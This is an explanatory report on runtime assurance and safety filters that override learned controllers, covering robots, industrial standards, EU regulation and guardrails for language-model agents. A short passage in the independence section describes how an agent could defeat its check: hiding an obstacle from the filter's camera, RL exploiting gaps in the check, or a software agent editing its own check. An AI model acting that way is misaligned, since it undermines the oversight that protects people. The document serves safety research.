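In runtime assurance, a component monitors an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. The controller can be a person or a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with the rescue of an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up.

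Testing alone cannot establish the safety levels that aviation requires. Commercial aviation counts a failure as extremely improbable if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. To support that rate at 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours of flight without a failure, or some 340,000 years. They would have to start again with each new version of the controller. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying the separate check that overrides the controller is a quicker route to certification.

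The Simplex architecture is an early design of this kind. It pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes it as a switching rule, which in the notation used earlier is

u = a if action a leads to a state in the safe set after one step, and u = b(x) otherwise

Here b is the verified backup controller, which never takes the robot out of the safe set. Both branches lead to a safe next state, so the rule can repeat forever. The least-restrictive switching described earlier has the same form and uses a computed value function to mark the edge of the safe set.

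Computer scientists developed a similar idea for reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds a shield from a written specification and an abstract model of the environment. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield replaces an action only if it is unsafe. Most filters on generative policies are post-posed, since nobody can list all the safe action chunks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of the work for small simulated worlds. In one, an agent on slippery ground has to reach a goal without falling into lava. The software generates a model of the world and computes the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava. The designer sets a threshold that determines how cautious the shield is.

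Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) brought these traditions together in *The Safety Filter*. According to *Physical AI* (2026), they describe every safety filter as a monitor that evaluates the proposed command and an intervention that replaces an unsafe one. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions and predictive control among the methods that fit this description. A barrier filter uses the barrier condition as its monitor and the quadratic program as its intervention, while a stopping filter uses the reachable-set check to monitor and the stored braking manoeuvre to intervene.

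### The argument and its premises

The case for putting such a layer over a learned agent rests on five premises:

1. The check is simpler than the agent, so people can verify it even when they cannot verify the agent.
2. The check does not rely on the agent's judgement.
3. A designer can write the harm as a constraint.
4. The filter's model of the world is good enough for its predictions to hold.
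5. A safe fallback exists at every moment.

A check's simplicity and independence are reasons to add one instead of only improving the agent. The constraint, the model and the fallback determine whether the check works.

### How simple the check is

Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. A company could therefore replace its policy every month and keep the same safety proof. Separate verification matters a great deal for VLA models because the largest have hundreds of billions of parameters, whereas a barrier filter solves one small quadratic program per command.

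Each new policy would still need to be tested on the task, because a filter can reduce success much more for one policy than for another, as it did for π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

A more serious objection is that the quadratic program is only one part of the filter, and the rest may not be simple. In VLSA, the safety claim also depends on a large neural network picking out the right object, such as a milk carton. A designer can respond by relying on fewer components. VLPSA does not need a network to name the obstacle, and it collided less often than VLSA but left more tasks unfinished.

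Verifying the filter's code is also becoming easier, because AI can now write machine-checked proofs about software. They could show that the code never crashes and that it correctly solves its quadratic program, but not that the camera detects every obstacle or that nobody's hand moves faster than 2 m/s. For example, VLPSA collided with objects missing from its map, which even perfect code would not have prevented.

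### How independent it is

The F-16's system did not need a conscious pilot, and the barrier theorem similarly holds for any action a policy might sample. But a filter that does not depend on the policy's reasoning can still fail at the same moments as the policy.

Suppose a policy proposes an unsafe action in 1 of 100 decisions, and the filter misses 1 in 100 unsafe actions. If the two errors are independent, an unsafe action reaches the motors once in 10,000 decisions. Now suppose that half of the unsafe proposals happen because glare hides an obstacle from a camera that the filter also uses. The filter misses all of these, so an unsafe action reaches the motors about once in 200 decisions. Giving the filter its own sensor would remove this shared cause. Some designs instead make the filter depend on the policy. The attention-guided filter described earlier, for example, relies on the policy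 to identify the target.

The theorem covers hostile actions as long as its assumptions hold, but an agent could also make those assumptions false. For example, a robot could push an object out of the camera's view and later hit it with its arm. Imitation learning gives a policy little reason to do this. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it rewards exploiting any gap in the check that leads to a higher score. A software agent might be able to edit its check if both run on the same computer.

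Industrial standards already address a version of this problem in which the threat is an outside attacker. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. They note that an intruder could switch off safety functions remotely. The new edition requires manufacturers to assess such threats and sets out ways to verify safety settings, such as checksums that reveal changes. The same precautions make sense when the agent itself might interfere with the safety functions.

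### Whether the harm fits in a formula

Limits on collisions, joint positions and contact forces can be written as formulas, but a constraint against spilling candy cannot. A filter that learns this constraint from labelled images loses its guarantee.

Even with exact formulas, a designer can leave something out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that most driving filters check only the next manoeuvre, such as whether it avoids a collision and stays on the road. A car could pass every such check and still use up the budget it needs to reach its remaining checkpoints. The paper proposes checking each high-level command against the rest of the mission, including the remaining budget. This works because the budget is another number the filter can track.

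A filter that prevents only some harms can still be worth having. A robot arm that sometimes spills candy but never hits anyone is safer than one that spills candy and hits people. But people may read "provably safe" as a claim about the whole robot, when the proof covers only one constraint.

### Whether the model is good enough

Every guarantee in this field is about a model, and Hobbs and colleagues state that such guarantees are invalid if the real system deviates significantly from its model. Suppose the shield for the slippery ground uses a model in which each step beside the lava carries a 0.1% chance of slipping in. A path with 20 such steps has a risk of about 2%, so a shield that permits up to 5% allows it. If the real chance is 1% per step, the shield has allowed a path with a risk of about 18%.

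The usual response is to replace the estimate with a bound. Stopping filters allow for every place a hand could reach at a given top speed, rather than predicting where it will go. In a second test world, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* likewise assumes that an adversary chasing the agent may make the worst possible move. The guarantee then holds for any behaviour within the bound, and engineers can check the bound by measuring how fast people reach.

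Wide bounds make the robot cautious, and a bound on what people and objects might do can become so wide that the filter rejects every useful action. The assumptions listed earlier for geometric guarantees, such as a complete map, are also hard to bound. A designer cannot tell from the visible obstacles how many others the camera has missed. The model is therefore the weakest premise for robots in cluttered homes, but it is much stronger for an arm in a fenced cell whose contents rarely change.

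### Whether a safe fallback exists

For a robot arm, the fallback is usually a failsafe plan that ends in a stop. Vehicles that cannot stop need a different fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft that circle in clear airspace and spacecraft that coast on a safe orbit. A spacecraft inspecting another can switch off its engines and follow an ellipse centred on the other spacecraft. It can wait there if the ellipse's closest point to the centre is farther away than the required clearance.

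The premise fails if the robot is already in a state from which no fallback works, so the filter has to intervene before then. *Physical AI* adds that the filter needs enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching, and rules for when the controller takes over again. Without such rules, control could switch back and forth between the filter and the controller.

In some tasks, a robot has no acceptable way to pause safely. For example, a robot supporting a person halfway out of bed can neither let go nor wait indefinitely. A designer can still use a filter by restricting the task to states from which some verified motion ends safely. If the task has no such states, the filter can reduce the risk but cannot guarantee safety.

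### What standards and law require

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that factories cannot use VLA models as unconstrained controllers and must surround them with certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops. ISO 10218 specifies many of the certification requirements for industrial robots.

One requirement is reliability. The 2025 edition generally requires performance level d, which allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million, or one in roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation. Small robots that meet limits on mass, force and speed can use a lower level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that a designer can also depart from the default level for a given function after a more thorough risk assessment. These ratings apply to the whole safety control system, including its hardware, so even a barrier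 filter with a flawless proof would not meet them if it ran on a computer that might freeze.

Hartmann and colleagues also describe how the formulas for how far a robot must stay from people have moved from a separate specification into a binding part of the standard. These formulas account for the person's speed and the robot's reaction time, much like the reachable sets in a stopping filter. The new edition also includes safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, which such a filter needs as inputs.

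ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be validated as collaborative. The same arm may be safe with a sponge and dangerous with a knife. This is a problem for VLA models, whose main attraction is that a user can give them a new task in a sentence. Each new tool or workplace may introduce hazards that the original validation didn't cover.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction changed the date from 14 January, which some documents still give. The regulation lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but six high-risk categories require an outside assessor, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). Two of them cover safety functions that rely on machine learning, either in a separate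 safety component or in a system embedded in a machine. The wording, as IBF Solutions quotes it, refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the check separate from the policy. If a conventional filter performs the safety function, the policy it supervises may not count as part of that function. A learned filter like those for candy bags would be much closer to the high-risk categories, although it is unclear from the quoted phrase whether a network that has stopped learning is still "self-evolving". Many filters fall between these cases because they apply fixed geometry to the output of a learned detector. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. If the filter can't stop the robot for someone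 the detector has missed, the detector is part of the safety function.

A July 2026 amendment exempted machinery from the direct application of most high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change, arguing that AI now performs safety-critical functions whose failure could kill workers. EUROGIP argues in effect that the change moves the obligations without abolishing them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply to machines with AI.

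### Guardrails for software agents

Most safety checks on language models classify text and block what looks harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too narrow for an agent that acts over many steps, because a harmless-looking action can make later harm unavoidable. They propose control-theoretic guardrails, which apply the safety-filter design to language-model agents. The table compares what is available to each kind of filter.

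| | Robot arm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles, speeds and nearby objects, measured by sensors | Files, accounts and web pages, plus what other people know and intend |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion with an error bound | Program rules, plus people's reactions, which follow no known equations |
| Constraint | Limits on distance, speed or force | Clear for a budget or a permission, unclear for deception |
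| Fallback | A verified stop | Refuse, undo or ask a person, but a sent message stays sent |

In one experiment, an agent had to bring a shopping cart below a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. The safety margin was the budget minus the cart's total. A myopic agent removed cheap items first and ran out of removals. With a 1-billion-parameter language model as the guardrail, 7 of 8 carts were within budget, compared with 5 of 8 for an unmodified model eight times as large. GPT-4o also succeeded on 7 without special training, and eight carts are too few to rank the systems.

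A payment service that declines any purchase over $50 would enforce the same budget every time with a few lines of code. The shopper might end up with nothing, just as a robot that stops leaves its task unfinished. This kind of check suits constraints on payments, file access or network connections because the agent has to go through a single interface that the check controls.

In a driving test where stopping was not an option, the agent read a text description of a simulated road and chose when to steer. When the guardrail's fallback drove throughout, the car reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. With a version that had access to the car's true state, it reached the goal safely in 85% and failed in 13%. Pandya and colleagues also compared the guardrail with a monitor that only blocks actions. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended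 whenever it raised an alarm, and the car reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a separately trained fallback to the monitor hardly helped, since the alarm often came too late for the car to recover.

The guardrail's monitor was too optimistic, flagging only 56% of the actions from which the fallback then failed to recover. Like the learned filters for robots, the guardrail is a set of networks without a verified error bound, so the theory behind it does not guarantee safety. Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that training needs a simulator with reliable signals of harm, which many software tasks lack, and that each guardrail enforces one fixed specification.

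A software agent's fallback may also depend on someone else. In a third test, Pandya and colleagues gave the agent the correct steering direction, but it could only advise a simulated driver. Its advice reduced failures from 55% to 25% with an ordinary driver, but only from 68% to 57% with a driver who ignored anything that did not sound urgent. *Human-AI Safety* gives a similar example from conversation, in which an assistant should specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user microwaves the wrong one. To predict this accident, a filter needs a model of what the user will do with the advice.

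### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI systems in general. It describes three required components: a world model that predicts the system's effects, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the predicted effects against the specification. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. A stopping filter fits this pattern closely. Its world model is the arm's motion and the reachable sets, its specification is the contact rule, and its verifier is the overlap check.

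The main objection is that a proof relative to a world model is only as good as that model. The risk of harm satisfies

P(harm) ≤ P(the model is wrong) + P(harm, and the model is right)

Suppose the verifier bounds the chance of failure at one in a million if its model is adequate, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof would not improve it. Engineers can reduce the chance of an important omission for a robot cell by measuring braking times and hand speeds. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate that chance for an agent that writes to millions of people.

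*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model does not have to be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the setting. It also allows a set or distribution of models instead of one, and recommends overestimating the possible effects where feasible. Overestimating works well for bounded physical quantities but much less well for open-ended tasks. A cautious model of what people might do with advice would include harmful uses of almost any advice, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. A narrower specification, such as requiring a person's approval for every money transfer by the agent, avoids this problem because it depends on software the designer controls. But it leaves out harms that do not pass through that software, such as persuading the person to approve a bad transfer.
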